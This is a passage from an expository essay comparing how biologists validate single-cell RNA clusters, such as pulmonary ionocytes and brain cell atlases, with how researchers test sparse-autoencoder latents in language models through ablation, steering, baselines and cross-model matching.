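Even with a well-chosen random network, latents cannot be compared one by one as genes can. ClusterDE compares *FCGR3A* in the real data with *FCGR3A* in the synthetic data, but an SAE trained on a random network has different latents, so a latent from the trained network has no counterpart. A researcher can still compare how many latents from each network pass a given threshold. If 80 of 100 latents from the trained network have good descriptions, and so do 70 of 100 from the random one, then a good description is very weak evidence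 that training produced the latent. A threshold that also required high token entropy would probably exclude most of the random network's latents, but it would also exclude any latent from the trained network that really does represent a single word.

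## Validation by independent measurement and by intervention

Null models can show that an analysis finds categories where there are none, but they don't reveal whether the real data are distorted. If broken cells or stray molecules have distorted the counts, further analysis of the same counts will usually reproduce the error. A different kind of measurement, such as staining intact tissue, is unlikely to have the same error.

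Suppose a new cluster has an even chance of being a real cell type. Suppose also that distinctive marker genes turn up in 95% of real clusters but also in 90% of artefacts, because the clustering program grouped the cells by those same genes. Finding markers then raises the probability that the cluster is real from 50% to only 51%. A second marker-finding program adds almost nothing, since it would find markers for the same reason. If staining finds cells with the predicted proteins for 80% of real clusters and 5% of artefacts, a positive stain alone raises the probability from 50% to 94%.

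Staining can show that a kind of cell exists, but researchers usually have to add or remove those cells to learn what they do.

### The pulmonary ionocyte

Two groups found the same unexpected cluster of cells in the lining of the airways. Plasschaert, Žilionis and colleagues (2018), in *A single cell atlas of the tracheal epithelium*, sequenced 7,662 cells from mouse windpipes and 2,970 human airway cells grown in culture. Montoro, Haber and colleagues (2018), in *A revised airway epithelial hierarchy includes CFTR-expressing ionocytes*, sorted 7,193 mouse cells into seven clusters, six of which matched known cell types. The seventh had only 26 cells. Their gene activity resembled that of ionocytes, which regulate salt in the skin of frogs and fish, so the new cells became known as pulmonary ionocytes.

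The cluster attracted attention because its cells were rich in RNA from *CFTR*, the gene whose mutations cause cystic fibrosis. The gene encodes a channel that lets chloride through the cell membrane. In the mice that Montoro and colleagues sequenced, ionocytes made up 0.42% of the cells but contained 54.4% of the *Cftr* RNA. Ciliated cells, which are far more common, contained 1.5%.

A cluster of 26 cells could easily be debris, pairs of cells caught in one droplet, or an artifact of the clustering resolution, so both groups looked for the cells in other ways. Plasschaert and colleagues stained human cultures for FOXI1, a transcription factor they had identified as a possible marker from the RNA counts. The 1% to 2% of cells that contained it lacked the marker proteins of basal, secretory, ciliated and neuroendocrine cells. Montoro and colleagues used mice engineered so that cells with an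 active *Foxi1* gene glow green, and counted about 1,000 of these cells on the surface of each windpipe. An antibody against the CFTR protein labelled the same cells.

The team also checked where ionocytes come from. In another line of mice, a drug switched on a permanent colour in basal cells, the stem cells of the airway, and their descendants inherited it. Over 60 days, the coloured share of ionocytes rose substantially. When the team coloured club cells instead, very few ionocytes were coloured. Ionocytes are therefore very unlikely to be a passing state of club cells, which gene counts from a single time point could not have ruled out.

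As a last check, Plasschaert and colleagues tried to produce ionocytes by using a virus to add extra *FOXI1* to human cultures. The cultures then contained 23 times as many ionocytes, with the same gene activity as natural ones. The ionocyte is among the best-supported clusters, and *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates* calls it arguably the first new airway cell type that single-cell sequencing revealed.

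### What ionocytes do

The evidence about the role of ionocytes was weaker from the start. Plasschaert and colleagues treated human cell cultures with DAPT, a drug that blocks the Notch signalling pathway. The number of ionocytes fell, and so did the electrical current that CFTR carries across the sheet of cells. In cultures from seven donors, the current correlated more strongly with the number of ionocytes (0.83) than with the number of ciliated cells (0.44). The researchers concluded that ionocytes were a major source of CFTR activity.

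But with seven donors, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.97, and for the second from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the donor data alone could not show which cells mattered more. DAPT also affects every cell that depends on Notch. When Montoro and colleagues deleted *Foxi1*, mouse cultures lost 88% of their *Cftr* RNA and their mucus thickened, but the current that a CFTR-blocking drug could stop increased. They attributed the increase to other channels compensating for the loss.

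Three years later, Okuda, Dang and colleagues corrected this account for humans in *Secretory Cells Dominate Airway CFTR Expression and Function* (2021). They sequenced cells freshly isolated from large and small airways. Ionocytes had the most *CFTR* RNA per cell, but secretory cells held more in total because there are so many of them. For example, if 1 cell in 200 carries 20 copies and another 80 carry one copy each, the common cells together hold four times as much as the rare one. In cultures, chloride secretion rose and fell with the density of secretory cells, not of ionocytes. In cells from people with cystic fibrosis, adding a working *CFTR* gene restored secretion when the gene went into secretory cells but not when it went into ciliated cells.

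Later experiments suggest that human ionocytes may mainly absorb chloride rather than secrete it. *Puzzle resolved*, a commentary on one of these experiments, describes CFTR as serving absorption and secretion in different kinds of cell. Srivastava, Attar and colleagues (2026), in *A notch-regulated cell type in human airway epithelia*, removed ionocytes from six human cultures by disrupting *FOXI1*. Passive inward flow of chloride disappeared, while active secretion barely changed (12.4 microamperes per square centimetre, compared with 12.3 in untreated cultures). DAPT reduced secretion to 2.8 and left the inward flow intact. The drop in current that seemed to implicate ionocytes in 2018 may therefore have come from the loss of other cells that DAPT removed.

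Srivastava and colleagues suspect a small group of secretory cells, because DAPT reduced these cells significantly, while the drop in ionocytes was not significant. That comparison is weak, since both populations fell by about half. The *FOXI1* result is stronger evidence, and it agrees with an earlier experiment described in *Mucins and CFTR*, in which genetically removing ionocytes also left secretion in human cells intact.

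Results differed in ferrets, whose lungs develop cystic fibrosis much as human lungs do. Yuan, Gasser and colleagues (2023), in *Transgenic ferret models define pulmonary ionocyte diversity and function*, found that deleting *FOXI1* cut the CFTR-dependent chloride current in airway cultures by 69%. The animals also cleared mucus poorly. Because the deletion damages the kidneys too, a more precise experiment removed *CFTR* only from cells with active *FOXI1*, and these animals also had poorer mucus clearance than before the removal. *Ionocyte CFTR Coordinates Chloride Absorption and Secretion to Balance Airway Fluid*, another ferret study, concludes that ionocytes need CFTR both to absorb and to secrete chloride.

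| Airway cells | Intervention | Effect on CFTR-dependent current |
|---|---|---|
| Human (Plasschaert and colleagues) | DAPT | Fell |
| Mouse (Montoro and colleagues) | *Foxi1* deleted | Rose |
| Ferret (Yuan and colleagues) | *FOXI1* deleted | Fell by 69% |
| Human (Srivastava and colleagues) | *FOXI1* disrupted | Secretion unchanged, inward flow lost |
| Human (Srivastava and colleagues) | DAPT | Secretion fell, inward flow unchanged |

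The existence of ionocytes is about as well established as anything in this field, but their measured contribution to chloride transport depends on the species and the experimental setup. Researchers could not have learned either fact from the original cluster.

### Recording a neuron before sequencing it

Validating the ionocyte took years of separate experiments. For neurons, a method called Patch-seq collects several kinds of evidence from the same cell. A researcher seals a fine glass pipette onto a neuron in a slice of brain, injects steps of current and records how the neuron fires. The pipette also fills the cell with biocytin, a molecule that later makes the cell's branches visible, and draws out RNA for sequencing. Software then uses the RNA to assign the neuron to a cluster in an existing atlas. The cluster was defined without data on firing or shape, so researchers can use both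 to test it.

According to *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, researchers did this for more than 1,300 neurons from the motor cortex of adult mice and assigned them to 77 RNA-defined types ("t-types"). They recovered the shapes of about half the cells. The method is slow, and it samples few cells of rare types. Even the average type has only about 17 cells, about eight of them with a known shape.

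*Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells* (Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) applied Patch-seq to inhibitory neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Cells within most t-types had consistent firing and shape, which is good evidence that many RNA clusters reflect something beyond RNA. The team then combined all three kinds of data to define 28 "met-types", within which shape, electrical behaviour and gene activity agree and can predict one another. The layers containing a neuron's axon branches were especially useful for telling met-types apart. The agreement within met-types is less independent than the agreement within t-types, because the team used all three measures to draw the met-type boundaries.

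Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) found in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* that broad families of neurons differed clearly in firing and shape, with almost no overlap. But within a family, neighbouring t-types often blended into one another, and cells with similar gene activity tended to have similar shapes and electrical behaviour. These measurements, which were not used to produce the clusters, support Zeng's recommendation of firm upper levels and fuzzier lower ones.

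Some of the finer t-types may still reflect real differences. Two types with the same shape and firing could connect to different cells or respond to different chemical signals, which these recordings do not capture. But a biologist who wants to claim that such a pair is distinct needs to find a difference of that sort, not just more marker genes.

### Clusters that came from the laboratory

Some clusters are stable and have clear marker genes, but arise from the way the laboratory handled the tissue. In *Single-cell sequencing reveals dissociation-induced gene expression in tissue subpopulations*, van den Brink and colleagues (2017) found a group of mouse muscle stem cells with high activity in *Fos*, *Jun* and several heat-shock genes, which could have marked an activated state. They traced the pattern to the enzymes and warmth that laboratories use to break tissue into loose cells. Some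 cells switch on stress genes during the hour or two this treatment takes.

Reanalyzing the counts could not have shown whether the RNA was present in the animal, because it was present in the cells when they were sequenced. Finding out requires changing the dissociation procedure or examining tissue that was fixed before the cells could respond to dissociation. The cluster would also pass a subsampling test, as would a split by sequencing depth.

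In other cases the RNA comes from another cell. When cells break, their RNA can enter droplets along with intact cells or nuclei. *Neuronal Ambient RNA Contamination Causes Misinterpreted and Masked Cell Types in Brain Single-Nuclei Datasets* (Caglayan, Liu and Konopka, 2022) found that most of this stray RNA in brain samples comes from neurons, and that it had contaminated every type of glia, the supporting cells of the brain. Nuclei that earlier studies had labelled immature oligodendrocytes turned out to be glial nuclei contaminated with neuronal RNA.

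The contamination largely disappeared when laboratories had physically separated neurons from glia before sequencing, which is the most convincing evidence. If glia made the neuronal RNA, they would have kept it after sorting. Removing the stray RNA by computer also revealed a rare population of true oligodendrocyte precursors. Most earlier studies of the adult human brain had missed these cells because the same error that created the false category had hidden them.

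A third case concerns how two clusters relate. Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *A single-cell atlas of the peripheral immune response in patients with severe COVID-19*, sequenced blood cells from seven patients and found a population they called developing neutrophils. On their plots, this population lay next to plasmablasts, which make antibodies, and a bridge of cells connected the two. They suggested that plasmablasts might be turning into neutrophils, which would be remarkable because the two belong to separate branches of the blood lineage.

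Alquicira-Hernandez, Powell and Phan looked for the same conversion in other datasets and found no evidence of it (*No evidence that plasmablasts transdifferentiate into developing neutrophils in severe COVID-19 disease*, 2021). The dispute is mainly about whether plasmablasts turn into developing neutrophils. The population of developing neutrophils is plausible, because other researchers have found immature neutrophils in severe COVID-19, partly by measuring proteins on the cells. DNA offers a more direct test of the conversion. A plasmablast inherits antibody genes that its ancestors permanently cut and rejoined, and a neutrophil that had once been a plasmablast would still carry those rearranged genes.

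### Ablation and steering

Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage here, because they can change any latent in an SAE and run the network again. In ablation they remove a latent's contribution from the activation vector, and in steering they add some of its direction:

ablation: h′ = h − z_i d_i

steering: h′ = h + a d_i

Here z_i is the activity of latent i, d_i is its direction, and a is a strength the researcher chooses. If a latent is labelled "French text", ablating it should make French words less likely as the next token, and steering with it should make them more likely.

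In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they steered the model by fixing this latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent's direction can cause behaviour that fits its label. It is weaker evidence about what the direction does in ordinary use, because the latent never reaches such values on its own. Adding *FOXI1* to airway cells has a similar limitation. It produced ionocytes, but also a group of cells that does not occur naturally. Plasschaert and colleagues thought this group might come from FOXI1 acting on the wrong genes.

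Ablation stays closer to normal operation but can miss a cause, as the *Foxi1* deletion in mice seemed to do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) similarly reported that when they removed one layer's contribution from a language model, later layers partly made up for it. An ablation with no effect may therefore mean that the latent is unimportant or that something else took over its role.

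Interventions also need controls, because almost any large change to an activation vector will alter the output. A researcher should check that an equally large change in a random direction has less effect, and that changing the chosen latent mainly affects what its label predicts.

### Comparison with simple baselines

Researchers can also test SAEs on systems where they know what the SAE should find. The toy models in earlier sections, which have planted features, provide the cleanest test, but real networks may be harder. A compromise is to use a network trained to predict moves in a board game, where the position of every piece is known. Karvonen and colleagues did this with chess and Othello in 2024. They found that SAE latents recovered much of the board, but less than linear probes, which had the advantage of labelled examples.

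Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so SAEs are usually tested on practical tasks instead. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight evaluations, including how well single latents capture known concepts and whether removing latents makes a model lose specific knowledge. Better scores on the standard measures, reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably lead to better results on these tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, did slightly worse on the standard measures but much better at separating concepts.

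Comparing SAEs with one another doesn't show whether an SAE is needed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* using 113 datasets for yes-or-no text classification. They trained some classifiers on SAE latents and others directly on the activations.

Latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain extra information about the text. With unlimited labelled examples, a good classifier trained on the activations should do at least as well as one trained on the latents. But if latents correspond to meaningful concepts, they should help when examples are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differ from the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested all four conditions. SAE classifiers outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods and choosing the best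 by validation score did not consistently improve performance. Latents also helped to uncover flawed datasets, but the team later found that simple methods uncovered them too.

Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) reports that linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from training. Classifiers using about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority as a result.

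Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that prompting for a concept steered models better than every method tested that edits activations, and that SAEs did worse than several of those methods. The choice of latents partly explains the SAEs' poor results. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output. Using only the second kind made SAE steering two to three times as effective and competitive with supervised methods. Thus even an accurate label based on the passages that activate a latent may be of little use for predicting the latent's effects.

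These results are strong evidence against using SAEs as classifiers where good labels exist, but weaker evidence against treating the latents as discoveries. A cell type can be real even if knowing it does not improve a diagnosis that doctors can already make from the raw gene counts. A linear probe also needs someone to name the concept first, whereas an SAE may find a concept that nobody thought to look for. But this defense of SAEs requires showing that the unexpected latents are genuine, and for language models there is rarely an independent record to check them against.

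### An atlas of latents in two single-cell models

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two networks that each learned from about 30 million cells. These networks process the genes in a cell much as a language model processes the words in a sentence. Geneformer receives the genes in order of activity, while scGPT receives their activity levels. Each SAE latent therefore responds to certain genes in certain cells, and can be compared with decades of research on genes.

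The SAEs for Geneformer had 4,608 latents in each of 18 layers, with 32 active at a time. These and the smaller SAEs for scGPT produced an atlas of more than 107,000 working latents. To label a latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether those genes shared an entry in any of five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. If a pathway contains 100 of 20,000 genes, a random set of 20 would include 0.1 of them on average, so finding several is good evidence of a link. About 52% of the latents in Geneformer and 31% in scGPT received at least one label. For example, one latent was most active on *CDK1*, *CDC20* and other cell-division genes.

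Kendiukhov also ran an ablation test for the atlas, removing each of 50 labelled latents from layer 11 of Geneformer and comparing the change in the network's output at genes that fit the label with the change at all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36 and the largest was 114.5. But a latent's label comes from the genes on which it is most active, and removing a latent has its most direct effect where it is active, so some of this specificity is built into the test. The largest ratio also comes from dividing by an average change of about 0.002, and such an average can be small because increases and decreases at different genes cancel. In scGPT the median was 0.98, but that test used the same artificial activity level for every gene, so it is weak evidence for or against specificity.

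Kendiukhov then used the Leiden algorithm to group the latents by how often they were active together. Geneformer had an average of 7.8 groups per layer and scGPT had 6.3, which Kendiukhov takes as a sign that biology, more than the model, determines the number. But both analyses used a resolution of 1.0, and a different setting could have changed both numbers.

The hardest test used an experiment in which biologists had lowered the activity of one gene at a time in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. Kendiukhov chose 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors whose target genes are listed in a database. If Geneformer has learned which genes a factor controls, lowering that factor's activity should change the latents that represent its targets. At least one latent changed in 92 of the 100 cases, so the network's activity reflected the disturbance. But the changed latents matched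 the known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%), below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the mark of success.

The original SAEs were trained only on K562 cells, which may have provided too little variety. Kendiukhov trained new ones on an equal mixture of K562 and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. At the best of four layers, 5 of 48 factors (10.4%) passed. None of the five was among the three that had passed originally, which looks more like chance than improvement. If each of the 48 tests had a 5% risk of a false positive, 2.4 factors would pass by chance on average.

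The labels can be accurate even though the targets do not respond. Genes in one pathway tend to be active in the same cells, so a latent for the pathway helps a network predict some genes from others, even if the network has not learned which gene drives which. For example, two targets of the same factor rise and fall together although neither controls the other, and a network can use that correlation without representing the factor's role. The database match tests whether the genes belong together, while the knockdown tests whether one of them acts on the rest. Similarly, ionocytes were correctly described as rich in *CFTR*, but that description did not establish their part in chloride secretion.

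Kendiukhov concludes that the bottleneck is Geneformer, not the SAE. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the latents fail. Both sets of SAEs had the same design, sparsity and dictionary size, so both could miss the same information. A linear probe on Geneformer's activations would be a better test. The knockdown test did not include scGPT, and it had little power, with 20 cells per gene, fewer than three changed latents on average, and a database that lists only some of each factor's targets.

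A useful control would run the same test on the raw gene counts. If lowering a factor changes the counts of its listed targets in those 20 cells, then the information was in the data and the latents didn't capture it. If the counts don't change either, then the result of 3 out of 48 is more informative about the experiment than about the network.

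## Replication across studies and agreed catalogues

Biologists trust the pulmonary ionocyte partly because two groups found it independently, in different animals. Rerunning an analysis on one dataset cannot provide this evidence, because every run uses the same tissue. Testing new animals in the same laboratory would probably show whether a result came from a peculiarity of one mouse, such as a mild infection. But their cells would go through the same enzymes, equipment and software, so an error in the protocol could recur. Detecting that error would require cells processed in another laboratory.

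### Recognising a type in another laboratory's cells

Clusters are hard to compare between laboratories because each laboratory chooses its own names and clustering resolution. Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*, avoid relying on names by testing whether a cell type defined in one study can be recognised in another from its gene activity.

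Their program, MetaNeighbor, first calculates the rank correlation between every pair of cells across all the datasets and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1. It then hides the cell-type labels of one dataset. Each cell i in that dataset gets a score for a type A, such as "neuron", from its similarity w to the labelled cells elsewhere:

score = Σ_(j in A) w_ij / Σ_j w_ij

The numerator sums the cell's similarities to the labelled neurons, and the denominator sums its similarities to all the labelled cells, including the neurons. If a cell has similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to two labelled neurons and 0.3 and 0.1 to the only two other labelled cells, its score is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8.

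Finally, the program ranks the cells by score, reveals their labels and calculates the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen neuron ranks above a randomly chosen cell of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two neurons score 0.8 and 0.5 and three other cells score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the neuron ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The ranking compares cells only within one dataset, so a technical difference that affects all of them equally barely changes the AUROC.

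Broad cell types were easy to recognise. Using the most variable genes, MetaNeighbor separated excitatory from inhibitory neurons in new datasets with an AUROC of 0.99. Even randomly chosen genes did better than guessing, because the two kinds of neuron express so many genes at different levels.

For finer types, Crow and colleagues compared three studies that had identified a total of 45 subtypes of inhibitory neurons in the mouse brain. Two of the studies found 16 and 23 subtypes by clustering gene counts. The third picked out six by other means, including lineage and position, and biologists already knew their shape and firing. Crow and colleagues counted two subtypes as counterparts if they were each other's best match or had an AUROC of at least 0.95. By this rule, 24 of the 45 subtypes had a counterpart, and these formed 11 types. All six subtypes from the third study had a counterpart,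 which is the most convincing part of the result because clustering had not defined them.

Being each other's best match is weak evidence without a high score. If similarity scores between the 16 and 23 subtypes were random, each of the 368 possible pairs would have a 1 in 38 chance of being each other's best match, and about ten pairs would match by accident. The 11 types had AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00, far above what random scores would give.

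The score also depends on the comparison group, since a subtype is easier to tell from all other inhibitory neurons than from the most similar subtype. *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?* describes a later rule that compares the best match only with the next best and requires an AUROC above 0.7 in both directions.

The 21 subtypes without a counterpart may still be real. Nearly all the subtypes that one study named after the gene *Pvalb* scored above 0.9 against a single, broader type in another study, so the first study may have divided that type more finely. Crow and colleagues call their estimates "optimistic" because most of the clusters were originally defined by gene activity.

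### How experts relabelled the lung

A test like MetaNeighbor identifies matching types but leaves each study with its own labels. In *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease*, Sikkema, Ramírez-Suástegui and colleagues (2023) combined 49 datasets, with 2.4 million cells from 486 people, to give the cells common labels. Experts re-annotated only the core of the atlas, which has 584,444 cells from 14 datasets and 107 people. Software labelled the other three quarters of the cells by comparing them with the core.

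The team first translated every study's labels into a shared hierarchy with five levels, from "immune" down to types such as "naive CD4 T cell". They used a program called scANVI to reduce technical differences between the datasets, and then clustered all the cells together. To find clusters whose cells had conflicting labels, they calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of a cluster's cells that carried a given label. If all the labels agree, H is 0. If 75% of the cells have one label and 25% another, H is 0.56, which the team used as its threshold. Of 94 clusters, 33 were above it. In the immune cluster with the most disagreement, many cells labelled as monocytes or macrophages were actually a kind of dendritic cell.

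Six lung specialists then went through the clusters, using the original labels and the marker genes, and settled on 61 cell types. They kept the original label for 41% of cells, made it more precise for 28%, and changed it for 31%. Eighteen of the final types consisted mostly of cells that the original studies had labelled as something else. Twelve of these types were already known, and for each of them most of the specialists chose the final label or a more or less specific version of it.

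The 31% therefore measures how often the specialists overruled a study, which is not quite an error rate. They all looked at the same clusters, which depended on the software used to combine the datasets. Two other programs failed to put ionocytes and two other rare types into separate clusters, so specialists working from those results could easily have missed them. scANVI also takes coarse cell-type labels as input, which builds in some of the agreement at the upper levels of the hierarchy.

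The atlas has corrected at least one published claim. A study of lung cancer proposed the gene *ACKR1* as a marker of blood-vessel cells associated with tumours. Sikkema and colleagues found many cells with active *ACKR1* in the veins of healthy lungs, so the gene probably marks veins in general. The original study had too few blood-vessel cells to distinguish the two.

### From 49 types to 5,322 clusters

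In 2016, Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle sorted cells from the visual cortex of mice into 49 types. In 2018, they found 133 types in two areas of the cortex. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) describes the institute's catalogue of the whole mouse brain, which has four levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters.

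| Catalogue | Tissue | Cells | Finest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasic and colleagues, 2016 | One area of the cortex | About 1,700 | 49 |
| Tasic and colleagues, 2018 | Two areas of the cortex | About 24,000 | 133 |
| Yao and colleagues, 2023 | Whole brain | About 4 million | 5,322 |

The number of groups rose about a hundredfold, but much of the increase comes from including more of the brain. The number of cells rose more than two-thousandfold, and a clustering program can divide a large sample more finely than a small one. The chemistry also changed as studies moved from placing cells in separate wells to placing them in droplets. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how quickly biologists are discovering types. A fairer comparison would count only clusters from the same areas of cortex, at a similar resolution.

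The researchers' choices also affected the final number of clusters. Yao and colleagues began with 7 million cells and kept 4 million. Their first complete catalogue had 5,283 clusters. They removed some that contained debris or pairs of cells stuck together, refined the rest, and added nuclei for 33 clusters from parts of the brain where the usual method had lost cells.

In a test of the clusters, a classifier trained on four fifths of the cells labelled the remaining fifth with a median accuracy of 0.98 for subclasses and 0.87 for clusters. The upper levels are therefore easier to tell apart, as Zeng would expect. But the test is not replication, because the held-out cells had also been used to define the clusters and the marker genes.

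Measurements in intact tissue provide better evidence. The team measured 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells in thin slices of another mouse brain and found that most types occupied particular places. But they had chosen those genes to distinguish the clusters, and they assigned each cell to the cluster it matched best. These measurements were therefore better suited to locating a cluster than to showing that it should not exist.

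### Names, identifiers and versions

A catalogue is useful to other laboratories only if its names keep their meaning. The Cell Ontology, a shared dictionary of cell types, gives each type a permanent identifier, a written definition, a list of synonyms and links to broader types. A neuron, for example, is CL:0000540 whatever a study calls it. When the editors retire a term, its identifier remains and can point to a replacement. Types known only from sequencing or similar experiments can go into the companion Provisional Cell Ontology until biologists know enough to define them in the usual way.

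*A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) proposed a hierarchy of cortical cell types based on gene activity, with standard names and a probabilistic definition of each type. In *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain*, Miller, Gouwens and colleagues (2020) presented a system for tracking types from one catalogue to the next, which they compare to the way geneticists track gene transcripts as the reference genome is revised. Each version of a catalogue and each group of cells within it has its own identifier. A separate field holds a common name for groups that match across catalogues, so a later analysis can split a cluster without changing what an older paper meant by it.

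Researchers have agreed more easily on names for broad types. *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification* (Mao and Staiger, 2024) lists a few reliably identifiable kinds of excitatory neuron in the cortex, named for where their axons go. Together these cover about 56 types defined by gene activity.

Naming a cell type after a single marker gene can hide its match in another catalogue. Catalogues of primate brains include a subclass of inhibitory neurons, called Pax6, that mouse catalogues lack. In *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, Werner, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used MetaNeighbor to compare eight mouse datasets with the primate subclasses, and found that Pax6 does exist in mice, mostly under the name Sncg. The gene *SNCG* marks these cells well in mice, but in primates it is more active in a different branch of inhibitory neurons. Combining as few as ten marker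 genes recovered the expected matches between species. Werner and colleagues still used the published names to describe their results because other papers use them.

### Agreement that studies inherit

Studies can also agree because they share protocols, software or labels. Before the lung atlas, only two of the 12 labelled datasets in its extension included migratory dendritic cells. Software that copied labels from the atlas's core then found these cells in 28 datasets. All of those labels came from the same reference, so the 28 datasets are not independent replications. In a test on a separate lung dataset, the software labelled 68% of cells correctly and 14% incorrectly, and left 18% as unknown. If many studies use the software, they may well make the same mistakes.

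Researchers also use the atlas's labels to test new methods. For example, *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* takes them as the cell types in one of its datasets. A method that reproduced the specialists' mistakes would score well on such a test.

Brain catalogues overlap in a similar way. *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) came out on the same day as the atlas by Yao and colleagues. Several people worked on both, including Xiaowei Zhuang, whose laboratory measured genes that Yao's team had chosen to distinguish its own clusters. The two atlases are therefore less independent than atlases made by two unconnected teams.

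Some agreement between studies survives large differences in method. Crow and colleagues compared datasets from both whole cells and isolated nuclei, and one of the studies had defined its types without clustering. Werner and colleagues found matching subclasses in mice and five primate species, using data from several institutions and two sequencing methods. A fault in one laboratory's enzymes could hardly produce that pattern. But this evidence is much stronger for subclasses than for fine clusters, which often fail to replicate. Other kinds of measurement may also add little. In Patch-seq recordings, the revised mouse labels explained only slightly more of the variation in firing than the old ones.

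### Matching features across models

Training a new SAE on the same activations is another reanalysis of one dataset. Using a different language model is closer to sampling a new donor, or perhaps a new species. But two models have different activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't match latents by the angle between their directions. They usually run both models on the same text and match latents that are active at the same points in it. When the SAEs are trained separately, this method finds counterparts for only a minority of latents.

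*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trained one dictionary for four small language models from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same feature in all four. During training, the models process the same passage, and the active latents are usually selected using all four models together. Half of the time, one randomly selected model determines the active latents for all four. The loss also rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another model's latents.

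The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as a separate SAE for each model. When the 128 active latents were selected separately for each model, about 59 on average were the same across all four. Latent activity was 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as with separate SAEs matched afterwards.

Training rewarded much of this agreement, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, so they also tested models not used to build the dictionary. They froze the dictionary, trained only a new encoder and decoder for the added model, and found about the same correlation as before. This test is better but still not independent, because the new encoder learned to reproduce the latents obtained from the original models. It shows that the new model's activations contain the necessary information, but not that the model uses the same features. Repeating the test on a network with random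 weights would show how much of that information comes from the text alone.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result using a different design that translates each model's activations into a common space before applying a single SAE. Each model had 32 active latents, and about 24 of them were the same in any two models. This is a Jaccard overlap (the number of shared latents divided by the number active in either model) of about 0.6. The overlap was just as high for a model that was not used to train the SAE.

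Ognev and colleagues conclude that matching latents often respond to the same things but that models may use them differently. They scored how closely each latent was tied to a model's input and output, and these scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 between models. The models also learned from similar text, so a latent for citations might recur simply because citations recur in that text. Shared reference labels cause a similar problem in genomics.

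### Public catalogues of latents

The nearest equivalent to a cell atlas is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up latents from published SAEs. Language models write most of the latents' labels. For example, latent 28,666 from the first layer of Pythia-70M is labelled "terms related to cell types and characteristics in biological contexts". GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote this label after an automated request. The page lists no passages that activate the latent and has no comments, so readers cannot check the label there.

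Other researchers have found similar gaps. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), 27 of 140 latents had no description on the site. In *Follow the Features* (2026), three of the four most important latents had no recorded activations.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, checked 200 entries by hand. For 155, they could see no coherent pattern in the passages that activated the latent. Among the other 45 entries, 23 had an accurate label and 22 did not. All the entries came from one family of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, so the proportion may differ elsewhere on the site. Meng and colleagues also noticed that low-numbered latents, which in these SAEs are trained to capture the most important information first, were more often well labelled.

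A plausible label can be inaccurate. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels as responding to third-person singular verbs. Text written to fit this label did not activate the latent, because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

The site also stores test scores for some labels, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that these are hard to interpret. In the test, a language model reads a label and some passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the label. Passages that should fit had 1.9 marks on average, and those that should not had 3.6. A rule based on the number of marks in the second kind of passage, without using the label, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen found no sign that the models used this shortcut and does not conclude that published rankings of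 SAEs are wrong, but a high score in this test is weak evidence for a label.

The Neuronpedia labels carry some information. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) sorted latents into three categories by their activity, and a classifier given only the labels predicted those categories better than chance. The labels may be good enough for finding candidates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses them only as a cross-check on its own labels.

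### What the feature catalogues lack

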